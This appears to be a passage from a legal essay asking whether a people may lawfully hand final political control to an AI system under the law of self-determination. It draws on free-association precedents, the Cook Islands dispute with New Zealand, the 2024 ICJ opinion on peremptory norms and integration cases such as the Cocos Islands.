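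In *Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931), the Permanent Court of International Justice found by eight votes to seven that a customs union between the two countries would infringe the protocol (The Spectator, 1931). The Court was less sure about the peace treaty. Its President, Adatci, quoted in his dissent a passage from the Court's reasons conceding that the union might be consistent with the treaty, since it did not strictly endanger Austria's independence.

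Anzilotti, a judge in the majority, wrote in *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti* that under ordinary international law "every country is free to renounce its independence and even its existence", and that other States may accept the renunciation. Austria was an exception because the peace treaty had taken that freedom away. In his view, the treaty did this for the interests of Europe as a whole rather than for Austria's own good, since the main danger was that Germany would absorb Austria.

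Tarnia's voters can argue that a State may give up its independence unless a treaty forbids it. When the victors of 1919 wanted to stop Austria from giving up its independence, they wrote a special clause, and even that clause allowed it with the permission of the Council of the League of Nations. No treaty contains such a clause for Tarnia.

Anzilotti's definition of independence would help them too. He wrote that a State loses its independence only when it comes under the legal authority of another State, however heavy its other obligations. The majority apparently used a similar idea, since *The Customs Union Advisory Opinion*, a comment published at the time, reports that they equated independence with a separate existence and separate organs of government. In variants A and B, no other State has authority over Tarnia, and the AI system could count as one of Tarnia's own organs. Tarnia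 might therefore remain fully independent while its people governed nothing, which shows that a State's independence guarantees little to its people.

The opinion is a weaker precedent than the quotation suggests. Anzilotti stated his general rule in his own opinion, and the Court did not adopt it. Austria was also proposing to share a customs regime, not to end its existence as a State. And he was writing fourteen years before the Charter, when the law dealt with what a State could do and not with whether its people had agreed, so his rule would have allowed a king to give up his country's independence without the people's consent.

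East Germany is a better precedent on both counts, because it did end its existence, and at a time when self-determination was already a treaty right. In March 1990 East Germans elected a parliament in their first free election. That August the parliament voted, without a separate referendum, to join the Federal Republic under Article 23 of the West German constitution, and on 3 October East Germany ceased to exist. In the treaty that settled the international aspects of unification, the two German States, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States described unity as the will of the German people, freely exercising its right of self-determination. The governments most concerned thus treated the end of a State as an exercise of that right.

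They did, however, refer to one German people. If East and West Germans were a single people living in two States, that people merged its two governments into one in 1990 and did not surrender its self-government to anyone.

### The share that the people kept

East Germans lost their State, but they voted in the all-German election of December 1990 and could stand for the parliament that now made their laws. Under each status that Resolution 1541 allows, the people also keeps a part in governing. An independent or associated people governs itself, and an integrated people governs jointly with the people it has joined. A government that invites foreign troops also continues to govern. In none of these cases was a people held to have exercised self-determination by giving up every part in its own government.

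An AI system with final political control is not a community that Tarnians could join, because they could not stand for office in it or form a majority with its other members. Principle VIII requires both equality and effective participation in all three branches of government. Even if all Tarnians were equal under the system, as a defender might argue, they would all be excluded from government and so would not participate in it.

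A better reply for the defender is that the precedents show what peoples have chosen so far, not everything they may choose. Other States were the only available partners in 1960 and 1990, so it is unsurprising that power always passed to human beings. But this reply is unpersuasive for integration, because the Assembly made the people's share in government a condition of it rather than an accident of those cases.

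Only Anzilotti's rule goes further, since a State that placed itself under another's protection might have no share in the protector's government. It is also the oldest of the authorities and the least concerned with peoples. Padmanabhan (2014), in *The Human Rights Justification for Consent*, describes the modern right differently, as a continuing entitlement of peoples to use their States to direct their own development. He considers whether human rights law should bind States without their consent, and defends consent because it lets a people decide which obligations to accept. That defence assumes the people will still be able to decide next time. East Germans could go on directing their development through a larger State. Under variant B, Tarnians would still have a State but could no longer use it to direct their development.

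## The view that a handover is lawful only while it can be undone

Under this middle position, a people may delegate the exercise of self-determination but not give away the right itself. A people that can decide again later has arguably kept the right, however much power it has handed over.

Private law makes a similar distinction. A shop owner who goes abroad can give a friend a power of attorney to make every decision about the shop for months, but the owner still owns it and can normally cancel the power at any time. On the middle position, Tarnians could let an AI system govern them on terms like these. A lawyer who defends this position has to show that a people still has the right to self-determination after using it, and that the people cannot give that right up.

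### Whether the right outlasts its use

Two studies for the United Nations support the claim that the right continues. Gros Espiell (1980), in *The Right to Self-Determination: Implementation of United Nations Resolutions*, wrote that the right has "lasting force" and "does not lapse upon first having been exercised to secure political self-determination", because many former colonies still suffered from what he called neo-colonialism and their peoples needed the right in order to keep the sovereignty they had won. Cristescu similarly wrote that a people's right to choose its own political institutions "will always keep its validity", because depriving an independent people of this internal self-determination would completely undermine the principle.

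Both men were worried that others might take away a people's self-government. Gros Espiell's mandate covered only peoples under colonial and alien domination, which he defined as any domination from an external source that the people concerned "freely regards as such". New Zealand had told him much the same, adding that other States should accept a relationship that the people found benevolent and mutually satisfactory. By this test, Tarnians who welcomed the foreign company's system in variant C would not be under alien domination, but they would be once they changed their minds. That fits the middle position well, because the test depends on the people's present opinion rather than its opinion on the day of the vote. The test would not help Tarnians who turned against a system they had built themselves.

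The holder of a continuing right may also be able to give it up. A farmer can use her land every year without using up her ownership, and she can still sell it. Gros Espiell calls self-determination "lasting and inextinguishable" in his table of contents, but in the text he argues only that it lasts.

Members of the UN Commission on Human Rights faced this difficulty in 1952 when they debated whether peoples had "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources. According to Cristescu, one objection was that no such right could be permanent, since States could restrict their own sovereignty whenever they liked. The reply was that peoples should be able to dispose freely of their resources. This does not answer the objection, because disposing of something can mean giving it up permanently.

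Cristescu gives a better answer in his conclusions. He wrote that governments owe their existence and powers to "the assent of their people", and elsewhere that the people must express its will through periodic and genuine elections. If a ruler's powers depend on repeated assent, they should end when the people withdraws it. But Cristescu thought that a people's choice of political system did not directly concern international law, because each State alone could make it. His study therefore supports the claim that the right lasts more strongly than the claim that an international court could enforce it against Tarnia's constitution.

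The strongest support for this view comes from Principle VII of Resolution 1541, which leaves an associated people free to modify its status. In *Political decolonization and self-determination*, a study of the Dutch Caribbean, Hillebrink (2007) looked at how the committee that drafted the resolution understood this freedom. India's representative said that in free association a territory voluntarily renounced some aspects of its sovereignty but reserved the right to reconsider, and nobody contested this description.

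Hillebrink also cites James Crawford's comparison between associated States and the old colonial protectorates, which ran their internal affairs while another State handled their defence and foreign relations. For Crawford, the two essential differences are that the people of an associated State has accepted the relationship voluntarily and that it may choose another status. Without the freedom to choose again, only the people's original consent would distinguish free association from a protectorate.

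### What the Cook Islands and Niue delegated

The Cook Islands, a group of 15 islands in the South Pacific with some 15,000 people, entered into free association with New Zealand in 1965. Under the Cook Islands Constitution Act, New Zealand remained responsible for the islands' external affairs and defence, after consultation with their prime minister, but kept no power to make laws for them. As Hillebrink recounts, the islands' government gradually took over foreign relations. New Zealand confirmed in 1976 that the islands could make international agreements without its approval, and by 2005 the UN's treaty series listed 141 treaties they had concluded. The islanders thus stayed in the association but regained much of the power they had delegated.

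The Cook Islanders could also end their association with New Zealand. The Cook Islands parliament can amend the islands' constitution, but changes to the provisions on the association also need two-thirds support in a referendum, and New Zealand has no vote. The rules for Niue, an island of about 2,000 people, are similar. It is less certain whether New Zealand could lawfully end either association by itself.

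The best precedent for the middle position is the General Assembly's 1965 debate on the Cook Islands, which shows how much importance States attached to the option to leave an association. Socialist States and some Third World States argued that the islands were still a colony because they had not become independent. As a compromise, the Assembly dropped a reference to Resolution 1541 and promised UN help towards full independence, "if they so wish, at a future date". It also recorded that the islanders had control "of their internal affairs and of their future", although the committee kept that phrase by only 29 votes to 28, with 43 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the final resolution by 78 votes to none, with 29 abstentions. It therefore accepted the association as self-government, but recorded that independence remained available.

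No one in the Assembly opposed Niue's association in 1974, probably because the islanders had approved it in a referendum. The Cook Islanders had voted only in an election, though the UN supervised it.

Niueans were also in no hurry to govern themselves. In 1973 the head of Niue's government told the United Nations that they preferred the rule of New Zealand's administrators, whom they believed to be impartial because New Zealand had no stake in Niue. One scholar whom Hillebrink cites attributes this preference to a strong egalitarianism, which made Niueans unwilling to be ruled by one another. Tarnians who were tired of party politics might want an AI system to govern them for the same reason. Niue has kept some outside rule without giving up control. It occasionally asks New Zealand's parliament to legislate for it, and each law requires a new request.

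However, these precedents involve much smaller transfers of power than a handover. In the 1950s most of the General Assembly thought that an associated territory should have complete internal self-government, including the right to make its own laws, elect its representatives and appoint its judges. Hillebrink argues that a territory should also be able to delegate parts of its internal government if it can take them back and the arrangement has clear popular support. He doubts that the Assembly meant to allow this, and notes that lawyers don't usually read the resolution that way. Even his generous reading covers only "certain aspects" of internal government, whereas Tarnia's AI system would control all of it. A court could therefore hold that a handover must be reversible to be lawful and still reject some reversible handovers.

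### Associations with Britain and the United States

In 1967 the United Kingdom set up associations with six Caribbean territories, including Antigua, Grenada and Dominica. It gave them almost complete internal self-government but remained responsible for external affairs, defence and nationality. The British government decided whether a matter fell within one of these areas, and if the matter did, Britain could change the territory's laws. A territory that still disagreed after consultation had to accept the decision or end the association.

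The islanders had a right to leave, but while they stayed they had no legal means of challenging Britain's view of its own powers. At the United Nations, Syria criticised Britain's power to legislate for the islands without their consent. Most members of the decolonization committee objected instead that Britain had held no referendums. They concluded that decolonization was incomplete but did not settle whether the reserved powers were acceptable. All six associations had ended by 1983.

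For Tarnia, the important feature is Britain's power to decide the extent of its own authority. An AI system with final political control would have the same power over a much wider range of matters. If Tarnia's law reserved the electoral rules to parliament but let the system decide what counted as an electoral rule, the reservation would protect very little.

The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau have Compacts of Free Association with the United States. *A Union Restored* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the basic exchange as American economic assistance and federal programmes in return for unilateral defence access. The UN's Trusteeship Council and Security Council accepted these associations as a form of decolonization.

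The compacts appear to allow each people to leave by popular vote, while some American defence rights continue after a compact ends. If so, a people could recover its government some time before it recovered every power it delegated. This is tolerable where the surviving right is narrow, such as a right to keep other countries' forces out, but it would not be if Tarnians repealed their handover law and the AI system still commanded the army for another thirty years.

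### The Cook Islands' dispute with New Zealand

Since 2025 the Cook Islands has been a test of how freely an associated people can act when its partner objects. Relations with New Zealand had already worsened in late 2024 over a plan, since abandoned, for a separate Cook Islands passport, according to PINA's *Cook Islands and New Zealand sign defence and security pact* (2026). In February 2025 Prime Minister Mark Brown signed a partnership with China without first showing it to New Zealand. The subjects it covered included deep-sea mining and infrastructure. The broadcaster DW reported that it did not include security cooperation, but New Zealand thought the agreement could still affect its security.

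In response, New Zealand had paused almost NZ$30 million in funding by late 2025. CSIS puts this at more than 10 per cent of the Cook Islands' annual budget, and the islands' government had to revise its spending plans early. The sum mattered much less to New Zealand. AP's *New Zealand and Cook Islands sign a defense pact* (2026) notes that it was not a large part of the total funding New Zealand provides.

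The governments of New Zealand and the Cook Islands (2026) settled the dispute that April in their *Declaration on Defence and Security between New Zealand and the Cook Islands*. They described free association as "a voluntary relationship of mutual consent" and confirmed that the islands pursue their own foreign policy, "subject to the constitutional limits of free association". The Cook Islands agreed to give early notice of any matter that either government judges could affect New Zealand's responsibility for defence and security. It also agreed to turn to New Zealand first for support with defence, ports, banking, energy and telecommunications. Neither government may make agreements with third parties that would compromise these commitments. New Zealand restored the islands' funding in return.

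The two governments have since interpreted the declaration differently. New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, claimed that it put "massive limitations" on the agreements with China. *Cook Islands and New Zealand sign Declaration on Defence and Security* (2026), from the Cook Islands Office of the Prime Minister, presents consultation as "a practice of partnership, not a condition of it". Voters do not seem to have punished Brown for the quarrel. His party won the most seats in the August 2026 election, although AP's *Cook Islands Prime Minister Mark Brown expected to return to power* (2026) reports that local media found voters mainly concerned about inflation and the cost of living.

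This dispute was about foreign policy, and nothing suggests that New Zealand denied the islanders' right to vote for independence. But if a 10 per cent budget shortfall helped persuade the Cook Islands to accept new limits on its agreements, the prospect of losing all of New Zealand's support could easily deter its people from voting to leave. Independence might also put their New Zealand citizenship at risk. Tarnians would probably depend even more on a system that ran their whole government than Cook Islanders do on New Zealand.

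The case shows that a people can remain legally free to act while the consequences of using that freedom get worse. It does not prove that the islanders lack self-determination. Brown signed the agreements despite New Zealand's objections, and New Zealand was entitled to some say over how it spent its own money.

### Three conditions for a lawful handover

If a court extended the rules on free association to an AI system by analogy, the precedents would suggest three conditions. Tarnians would need a standing right to end the handover. The AI system could not control the procedure for ending it, and any penalty for leaving could not be so severe that it made the right unusable in practice.

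A standing right does not expire. A law that let Tarnians leave only in the first five years, or only if the AI system missed its economic targets, would not give them a standing right, because a people may want to govern itself again even when it has been governed well. The law may still require more than a simple majority to leave, as the Cook Islands' two-thirds rule shows.

But the same rule could be much harsher in Tarnia. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters adopted the system and that removing it required a two-thirds vote. If support later fell to 35 per cent, the system would stay, because the 65 per cent who wanted it gone would be just short of two thirds. A fairer rule would make leaving no harder than entering. Tokelau, another New Zealand territory, needed a two-thirds vote to enter into free association, and its draft treaty failed with 60 per cent, the same share as in Tarnia's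 referendum.

The procedure condition comes partly from Principle VII's protection of an associated people's constitution against outside interference. New Zealand cannot amend the Cook Islands' constitution or postpone a referendum there. Tarnia's AI system could do the equivalent unless the handover law stopped it. Parliament would need its own budget and the power to meet without the system's permission. Humans would have to keep the electoral roll, count the votes, judge disputes about the result and control enough of the police to enforce it. The people must keep final control over whether the system continues to rule, so the system could not have final political control over everything.

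The third condition requires distinguishing a penalty from an ordinary loss. If the AI system collects taxes more efficiently than officials did, Tarnians will lose that efficiency when they remove the system, and no law could prevent this. A contract that charged Tarnia twenty years of fees for leaving would be a penalty, and so would a pension cut that the system made because a repeal campaign had started. New Zealand's funding pause is harder to classify, because New Zealand had no evident duty to provide the money but paused it in response to how the islands had used their powers. A useful test is whether the loss follows from leaving itself or is imposed to discourage it. Even an ordinary loss could leave Tarnians without a real choice if it were large enough, for instance if hospitals could not operate without the system.

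### Applying the conditions to Tarnia

Variant A satisfies the standing-right condition because parliament can repeal the handover law by an ordinary majority at any time. It does not clearly satisfy the procedure condition, because the AI system has final political control until parliament acts and could make rules about elections or parliamentary sittings. A court that took the middle position could uphold the law only if the law protected parliament and the voting process from such rules. The court would also have to check the contract with the system's supplier for exit charges.

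Variant B gives the people no standing right to undo the handover, because its constitution forbids repeal. Its defenders cannot rely on a determined people's ability to overthrow the constitution and write another, because Principle VII protects change through constitutional processes, which do not include revolution. Integration also comes without a guaranteed way back, but it does not help their case, because an integrated people keeps its share in government.

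On the middle position, the wrong in variant B is the ban on repeal, not the adoption of the AI system, so a court could strike out the ban and leave the rest of the handover in force until parliament decided otherwise. The rule against saving parts of a void treaty would not prevent this, because variant B contains no treaty. Tarnia would then be in the position of variant A, with the same need to protect the procedure for repeal. This solution is attractive because it respects the 60 per cent who voted for the system without letting them decide for every later majority, but it requires a court that the system has not replaced.

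### Whether a right to leave weakens the commitment

Tarnia's movement might object that a handover is useful only if people cannot easily undo it. The country's politicians are deadlocked partly because no party trusts the others to keep a bargain. If an ordinary majority can remove the AI system, every party that dislikes a decision will campaign for repeal. The system will then have to avoid unpopular measures, as ministers did, and may never start a pension reform whose benefits take thirty years to appear.

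This objection has some force against variant A, where a single vote could end the arrangement. The middle position allows repeal to be harder. Tarnia could require two votes a year apart, or a referendum after parliament had voted. Such delays protect a policy from a brief swing in opinion but still let a lasting majority repeal it. The people could also bind itself on particular matters, for example by borrowing money for thirty years or granting a mining concession, without giving up its power to choose who governs.

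Experience with free association suggests that a people with the right to leave may choose to stay. The Cook Islands has stayed with New Zealand for more than sixty years, and Niue for more than fifty. Hillebrink cites a New Zealander's view that the Cook Islanders would have seized independence if the association had not worked. These long associations are encouraging but weak evidence, because economic dependence may also have kept the islands in. Britain's associated islands also had a right to leave, and those associations did not last. This may be partly because the islands had less control over how Britain used its powers.

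A revocable handover would still be a weaker commitment than a permanent one. Investors might charge Tarnia higher interest if voters could remove the system, and some long-term plans would fail. Supporters of the middle position accept that loss because a people cannot get out of an irrevocable commitment even when it was a mistake. Voters who regret a thirty-year loan can elect a government that will renegotiate it, but Tarnians who regretted a permanent handover would have no government of their own to negotiate for them.

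## The view that the peremptory rule does not reach a handover

A lawyer for Tarnia's movement could avoid the dispute about consent by arguing that the peremptory rule does not apply to a handover. She could argue that States have accepted self-determination as peremptory only for peoples under foreign rule. She could point out that Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties, and that a referendum is not a treaty. Or she could argue that the right protects a people from outsiders, whereas in variants A, B and D Tarnia's own State installs the system.

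### What the Court called peremptory

In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (2024) found that Israel's continued presence in occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. It also described self-determination as a peremptory norm for the first time, but only "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". No foreign army occupies Tarnia, so on a literal reading the finding does not apply to it.

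The Court did not explain the phrase, and the judges who wrote about it did not all read it the same way. *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* described the right as broad and indeterminate. In Judge Cleveland's view, it could most clearly be peremptory where it frees peoples from alien subjugation and foreign domination, as in decolonization. She noted that any occupation, even a lawful one, is likely to deny a people part of its self-determination for a time. She therefore read the phrase as referring to the features that made this occupation resemble foreign domination, namely annexation through permanent control and decades of suppressing self-determination.

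*Separate opinion of Judge Gómez Robledo* (2024) connected the phrase to the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence, which condemns alien domination. The judge argued that a prolonged occupation becomes alien domination, and that this justifies giving the right peremptory rank. He called the finding a fundamental step forward, although he thought the Court "still appears to hold back".

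*Declaration of Judge Tladi* calls the phrase "rather unclear". Tladi, a former Special Rapporteur on peremptory norms for the International Law Commission, understood the Court to mean that one element of the right, a people's freedom from a foreign occupation that impedes its self-determination, is certainly peremptory. Whether the other elements are also peremptory remained open because the case did not raise them.

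Tladi's reading seems the most natural, since a court asked about an occupation has little reason to rule on anything else. None of the three judges wrote that the right lacks peremptory rank outside occupation. But Cleveland and Gómez Robledo both explained its rank by pointing to foreign domination, and that explanation does not obviously extend to a government that Tarnians chose for themselves.

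The limiting words may also have had a narrower purpose. *Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded* (Arcari 2024) suggests that the Court was answering States that wanted to balance the Palestinians' right against Israel's security. Fiji, for example, had called self-determination "a relative right". If Arcari is correct, the Court was rejecting an argument about this occupation rather than defining the whole norm.

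Arcari also worries that the phrase makes the right peremptory "à la carte", with a rank that varies from case to case. He finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of peremptory norms as universally applicable. Judge Xue, whom he quotes, preferred to base the right's rank on international law in general rather than on "the special circumstances of Israel's occupation".

However, a rule can bind every State and still cover very little, so universality does not establish that the peremptory rule covers a handover. The Commission's list includes the prohibition of aggression but not the wider prohibition of force, and Austria complained that this was too narrow. Self-determination could similarly be a broad right with only a peremptory core. Tarnia's opponents would then have to show that this core includes a people's continuing self-government at home.

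The General Assembly's response to the opinion does not help those who would apply the peremptory rule beyond foreign occupation. In September 2024 it adopted a resolution, by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions, that called the Palestinians' right peremptory "in such a situation of foreign occupation". The States that voted for it thus repeated the Court's limit. This is only modest evidence of their views on other situations, because the resolution was about Palestine and did not need to address them.

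### How the Commission compiled its list

The list in the Commission's 2022 conclusions includes "the right of self-determination" without any such limit. Tarnia's lawyer would reply that the Commission never applied its own test to the right.

Conclusion 6 of the International Law Commission requires proof that States accept a norm as law and separate evidence that they accept it as one that allows no derogation. Under Conclusion 7, only the positions of States count towards that acceptance, and Conclusion 9 treats the work of expert bodies as a subsidiary means of identifying a norm. Yet the Commission, itself an expert body, filled the list with norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work. In its commentary, which Arcari quotes, the Commission concedes that it "did not apply the methodology it set forth".

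Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2021) criticised the same approach in an earlier draft. It traced the entry on the basic rules of humanitarian law to previous work in which the Commission had described those rules as peremptory. There, the Commission relied on statements by the International Court of Justice and offered no evidence that States accepted the rules as peremptory. The article recommended that the Commission either drop the list or test a few norms properly. The Commission kept the list despite criticism from several governments. The Netherlands saw "no added value" in it, Russia called it "unconvincing and contradictory", and Israel and the United States disputed the entry on self-determination.

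The result may still be correct despite the poor method, and Tladi's declaration supplies some of the missing evidence. Of the 86 States that commented on the Commission's conclusions in 2022, he counts only five that questioned whether self-determination is peremptory: Israel, the United States, Estonia, the United Kingdom and Morocco. In the proceedings that led to the 2024 opinion, statements on behalf of more than 100 States called the right peremptory, and no State disputed this.

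Arcari doubts that this is enough. The Commission requires a very large and representative majority, with support from different regions and legal systems, and he regards the five objectors as an important part of the international community. His objection is not very convincing, because the five come from several regions, and each of those regions has plenty of other States to represent it.

Tladi's larger figure depends heavily on statements by the African Union, the League of Arab States and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. These statements are an unreliable guide to what each member accepts, since Morocco belongs to all three organisations but is one of the five objectors. A State also did not necessarily accept the right's peremptory rank in 2022 just because it commented only on other parts of the conclusions.

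Even so, a court would probably find that most States accept self-determination as peremptory in some form, but it would be much harder to show that they accept it in a form that covers Tarnia. According to Tladi, India did not question the right's rank in 2001 but insisted that the right excluded secession, so governments can agree on a norm's rank while disagreeing about what the norm requires. The States in the 2024 proceedings were discussing an occupied people that wanted to govern itself, not a people that wanted to give up self-government.

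This disagreement also affected how the General Assembly treated the Commission's work. The Commission had recommended that the Assembly annex the conclusions and the list to a resolution and commend them to States. The Assembly could not agree on this in 2022 and postponed the matter, mainly, according to Tladi, because the list included self-determination.

In November 2023 a more cautious draft resolution on the work of the International Law Commission went before the Assembly's legal committee. It welcomed the end of the project and took note of the conclusions, the list and the range of governments' comments. It did not annex the list or commend it to anyone. When the Assembly takes note of a document, it neither approves nor rejects it, so a text of this kind gives Tarnia's opponents no endorsement to rely on.

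### Referendums and constitutions are not treaties

Even if a court found self-determination to be peremptory everywhere, Article 53 would not void the referendums in variants A and B, because it applies only to treaties. The restriction matters because a treaty gives each party a claim against the other under international law, and Article 53 removes that claim. Tarnia's referendum gives no other State a claim for Article 53 to remove.

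The Commission's conclusions on promises to other States and on acts of international organisations do not fill this gap, because they too concern only international obligations. None of the conclusions declares a national law or constitution void.

Peremptory norms still bear on national law, and Tarnia's lawyer would be wrong to infer otherwise. A parliament that legalised torture would not be making a treaty either, but its State would breach the prohibition of torture as soon as the police tortured someone. Conclusion 18, which rules out excuses for breaching a peremptory norm, applies to "any act of a State". Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a State also cannot rely on its own law to justify breaking a treaty. A constitutional amendment that gave an AI system permanent control could therefore breach a peremptory norm even though the norm did not void it.

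The UN Security Council has sometimes gone further and declared national laws invalid. The 2024 opinion cites a 1968 resolution in which the Council held that Israeli legislation and other measures that tended to change the legal status of Jerusalem "are invalid and cannot change that status". In 1984 the Council declared South Africa's new constitution null and void, even though white voters had approved it in a referendum the year before. That constitution gave the Black majority no seats in parliament.

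South Africa is the closer precedent for Tarnia, because its constitution concerned the State's own system of government and was approved by a popular vote. But that vote excluded most of the people, whereas Tarnia's referendum was open to the whole electorate. The case also shows that an international declaration of invalidity may have little domestic effect, since the constitution stayed in force until 1994.

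A country can give peremptory norms more effect by writing them into its constitution. Switzerland's 1999 constitution requires parliament to invalidate a popular initiative to amend the constitution if it violates mandatory rules of international law. Parliament had already rejected an asylum initiative in 1996 because it conflicted with the ban on returning refugees to persecution. If Tarnia had a similar clause, someone would have to decide before the vote whether self-determination forbids a handover. Without such a clause, Tarnian courts might apply the amendment even if other States regarded it as a breach.

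### When a people's own State acts

The strongest support for Tarnia's lawyer is that peoples usually assert self-determination against an outside power. In 2024 the Court considered four elements of the Palestinians' right, each in relation to Israel's conduct as the occupying Power: territorial integrity, protection against acts aimed at dispersing the population, permanent sovereignty over natural resources, and freedom to determine political status and pursue development. In variants A and B, Tarnia would keep its territory, its population and, at least formally, its resources. Only the freedom to determine political status and pursue development is clearly in doubt.

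However, the right still binds a people's own State. Common Article 1 imposes duties on every State that has joined the Covenants, not only those that administer colonies. In General Comment 12, the Human Rights Committee explained that a State owes these duties to its own peoples as well as to peoples elsewhere who cannot exercise the right. Tarnia therefore owes self-determination to Tarnians, and its lawyer can only argue that this duty is not peremptory.

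Arcari tests that argument with the example of a people whose own government practises systematic racial discrimination. Such a people could invoke self-determination under the General Assembly's 1970 declaration. But their right would not be peremptory on a literal reading of the Court's phrase, because no foreign State occupies the territory. Arcari asks whether the government could then lawfully delay the exercise of that right, and whether other States would be free to recognise the situation as lawful. He finds this result paradoxical.

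His example is a good reason not to read the Court's phrase literally, but it is weaker evidence that a handover breaches a peremptory norm. The prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid is peremptory in its own right, so other States would have to refuse recognition even if self-determination were not peremptory. Tarnia's AI system might govern every group in the same way, in which case its opponents would have no such separate ground.

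How governments treat one another also supports Tarnia's lawyer. If self-determination included a peremptory right to elected government, other States would have to refuse to recognise the rule of any junta that abolished elections for good. In practice, many States exchange ambassadors and sign treaties with such governments. They may condemn a coup, but they seldom act as though a peremptory norm forbade them to accept its results.

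This practice does not quite cover a permanent handover. A people under a junta has some prospect of governing itself again, because generals grow old, fall out with each other and sometimes hold elections. Tarnians under an irreversible AI ruler might have none. A court could therefore hold that a denial of self-determination at home breaches the peremptory rule only when it is complete and permanent. That would be a sensible line, but it would be new law. Under the Commission's test, a very large majority of States would have to accept it, and there is no evidence that they have considered it.

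### How exposed each variant is

Variant C is the most exposed to the peremptory rule because it is the only variant with both a treaty and a foreign partner. A court could therefore apply Article 53, and could find a breach without deciding whether the right is peremptory against a people's own State. A permanent treaty would resemble the 2024 case in another way, because the Court there treated the intention to exercise permanent control as a mark of annexation.

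The Oslo Accords of the 1990s are a useful comparison because a people's own representatives, the Palestine Liberation Organization, concluded them with Israel. In the 2024 proceedings, Israel, Fiji and Zambia argued that the Accords justified Israel's presence in the territory. The Court answered that they did not permit annexation or a permanent presence. Tladi thought the Court should have added that the Accords would be invalid under Article 53 if they breached the peremptory norm of self-determination, even if their terms did justify the occupation. On that reasoning, the signature of Tarnia's government could not make a treaty valid if it placed Tarnia under foreign domination.

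But the Palestinians negotiated under occupation, and Tarnia would not. If its voters approved the treaty freely, they could deny that anyone had subjugated them. The treaty would also look more like a purchase than like foreign rule if Tarnia ran the system on its own computers and the foreign State could neither alter it nor switch it off. Variant C would then be little more likely to breach the external side of the rule than a handover that Tarnia made alone.

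Variants A and B come under the rule only if a court finds that self-determination is peremptory against a people's own State. The rule is more likely to reach variant B, because its ban on repeal makes the loss of self-government permanent in law. In variant A, a court would struggle to find a complete denial of the right as long as parliament could still repeal the handover law.

Variant D is the hardest to bring under the rule because it involves no treaty, no vote and no single decision. International law can treat a series of acts as a breach, and the Commission's definition of a serious breach includes a systematic failure to fulfil an obligation. A lawyer would still have to show when Tarnia's growing dependence became unlawful. Longobardo (2025), in *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel*, criticises the Court for leaving unclear when even an occupation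 that began with a war in 1967 became unlawful. Dating the breach would be much harder where ministries had adopted a system one task at a time. If a foreign State controlled the supplier and used Tarnia's dependence to direct Tarnia's policies, variant D would involve the outside power that makes variant C vulnerable.

A handover that escapes the peremptory rule could still be unlawful, because States must also obey rules that are not peremptory, and most rules of international law are not. When the International Court of Justice told other States in 2024 not to recognise Israel's presence as lawful, it relied on Israel's duties to the whole international community and not on the right's peremptory rank. Cleveland approved of that reasoning, while Tladi objected that there is virtually no support for deriving a duty of non-recognition from anything except a peremptory norm. If the Court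 was right, Tarnia's neighbours might have to refuse recognition whether or not the right is peremptory. Common Article 1 and Article 25 of the Civil and Political Covenant would still bind Tarnia as treaty obligations, and the limits in its own constitution would still apply. However, Tarnia's government could at least try to plead necessity for breaching an ordinary obligation, which Conclusion 18 rules out for a peremptory one.

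## Choices that were hard to undo

Under any of the four views, a court would want to know whether international law has ever accepted a political choice that the people making it could not reverse. Integration is the most likely example, because Resolution 1541 guarantees the freedom to change status later to an associated people but not to an integrated one. The General Assembly approved integration for Greenland in 1954, for Alaska and Hawaii in 1959, and for the Cocos (Keeling) Islands in 1984. Only the Cocos decision came after the resolution.

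All four territories joined States with elected governments. Newfoundland comes closer to what Tarnia's movement wants, because in 1934 it gave up self-government and let unelected officials rule. Peoples did not yet have a legal right of self-determination, so Newfoundland's history is evidence of how such an arrangement can turn out but not of whether the law allows one.

### Greenland, Alaska and Hawaii

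Denmark's 1953 constitution changed Greenland from a colony into part of the kingdom, with two seats in the Danish parliament. Greenland's provincial council agreed, but Denmark offered it no other status, and Greenlanders did not vote in the referendum that approved the constitution. The General Assembly nevertheless declared in 1954 that Greenland had freely decided to integrate "on an equal constitutional and administrative basis". According to Hillebrink, the Assembly did not discuss the details. He suggests that Denmark benefited from being less unpopular at the United Nations than the other colonial powers, and that Greenland's strategic importance to the United States also mattered. The decision is therefore poor evidence of what the Assembly would have accepted if it had looked closely.

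Alaskans voted for immediate admission to the United States as a state by about five to one in August 1958, and Hawaiians did the same by about seventeen to one in June 1959. Neither ballot offered independence or free association, so anyone who rejected statehood was in effect voting to remain a territory. Adding those options may have changed little, since both territories had campaigned for statehood for some fifty years. The UN General Assembly's committee on colonial questions agreed unanimously that Alaska and Hawaii had achieved full self-government on an equal footing with the other American states, and the Assembly congratulated them.

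Neither state kept a right to leave. The United States Supreme Court had held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state could leave the Union only by revolution or with the consent of the other states. In 2006 Alaska's supreme court refused to let a secession proposal go to the voters, because secession would be unconstitutional.

Some writers want Hawaii returned to the UN's list of colonies, partly because the 1959 ballot offered so little choice. In 1999 a UN rapporteur suggested that Hawaii could be relisted because the 1897 treaty annexing it was invalid. Hillebrink finds the case weak, since the critics he cites do not show that Hawaii's population as a whole wants another status. Even if the critics are right that the original choice was defective, that would not show that a sound choice can never be final.

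### The Cocos (Keeling) Islands

The Cocos Islands are two coral atolls in the Indian Ocean, almost 2,800 kilometres from Perth. Tahmindjis's *Australia, the Cocos Islands and Self-Determination* describes how one family, the Clunies-Rosses, controlled them for well over a century. The family owned nearly all the land and employed almost everyone. It paid wages in plastic tokens that only its own store accepted, and islanders who left could not come back. Australia bought most of the estate in 1978 and helped the islanders set up an elected council. The islanders therefore had only a few years of very limited self-government before they decided their future.

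On 6 April 1984 the Cocos (Keeling) Islanders chose between independence, free association with Australia and integration with it. Integration received 229 votes, free association 21 and independence 9, and two ballots were invalid. All 261 registered voters took part.

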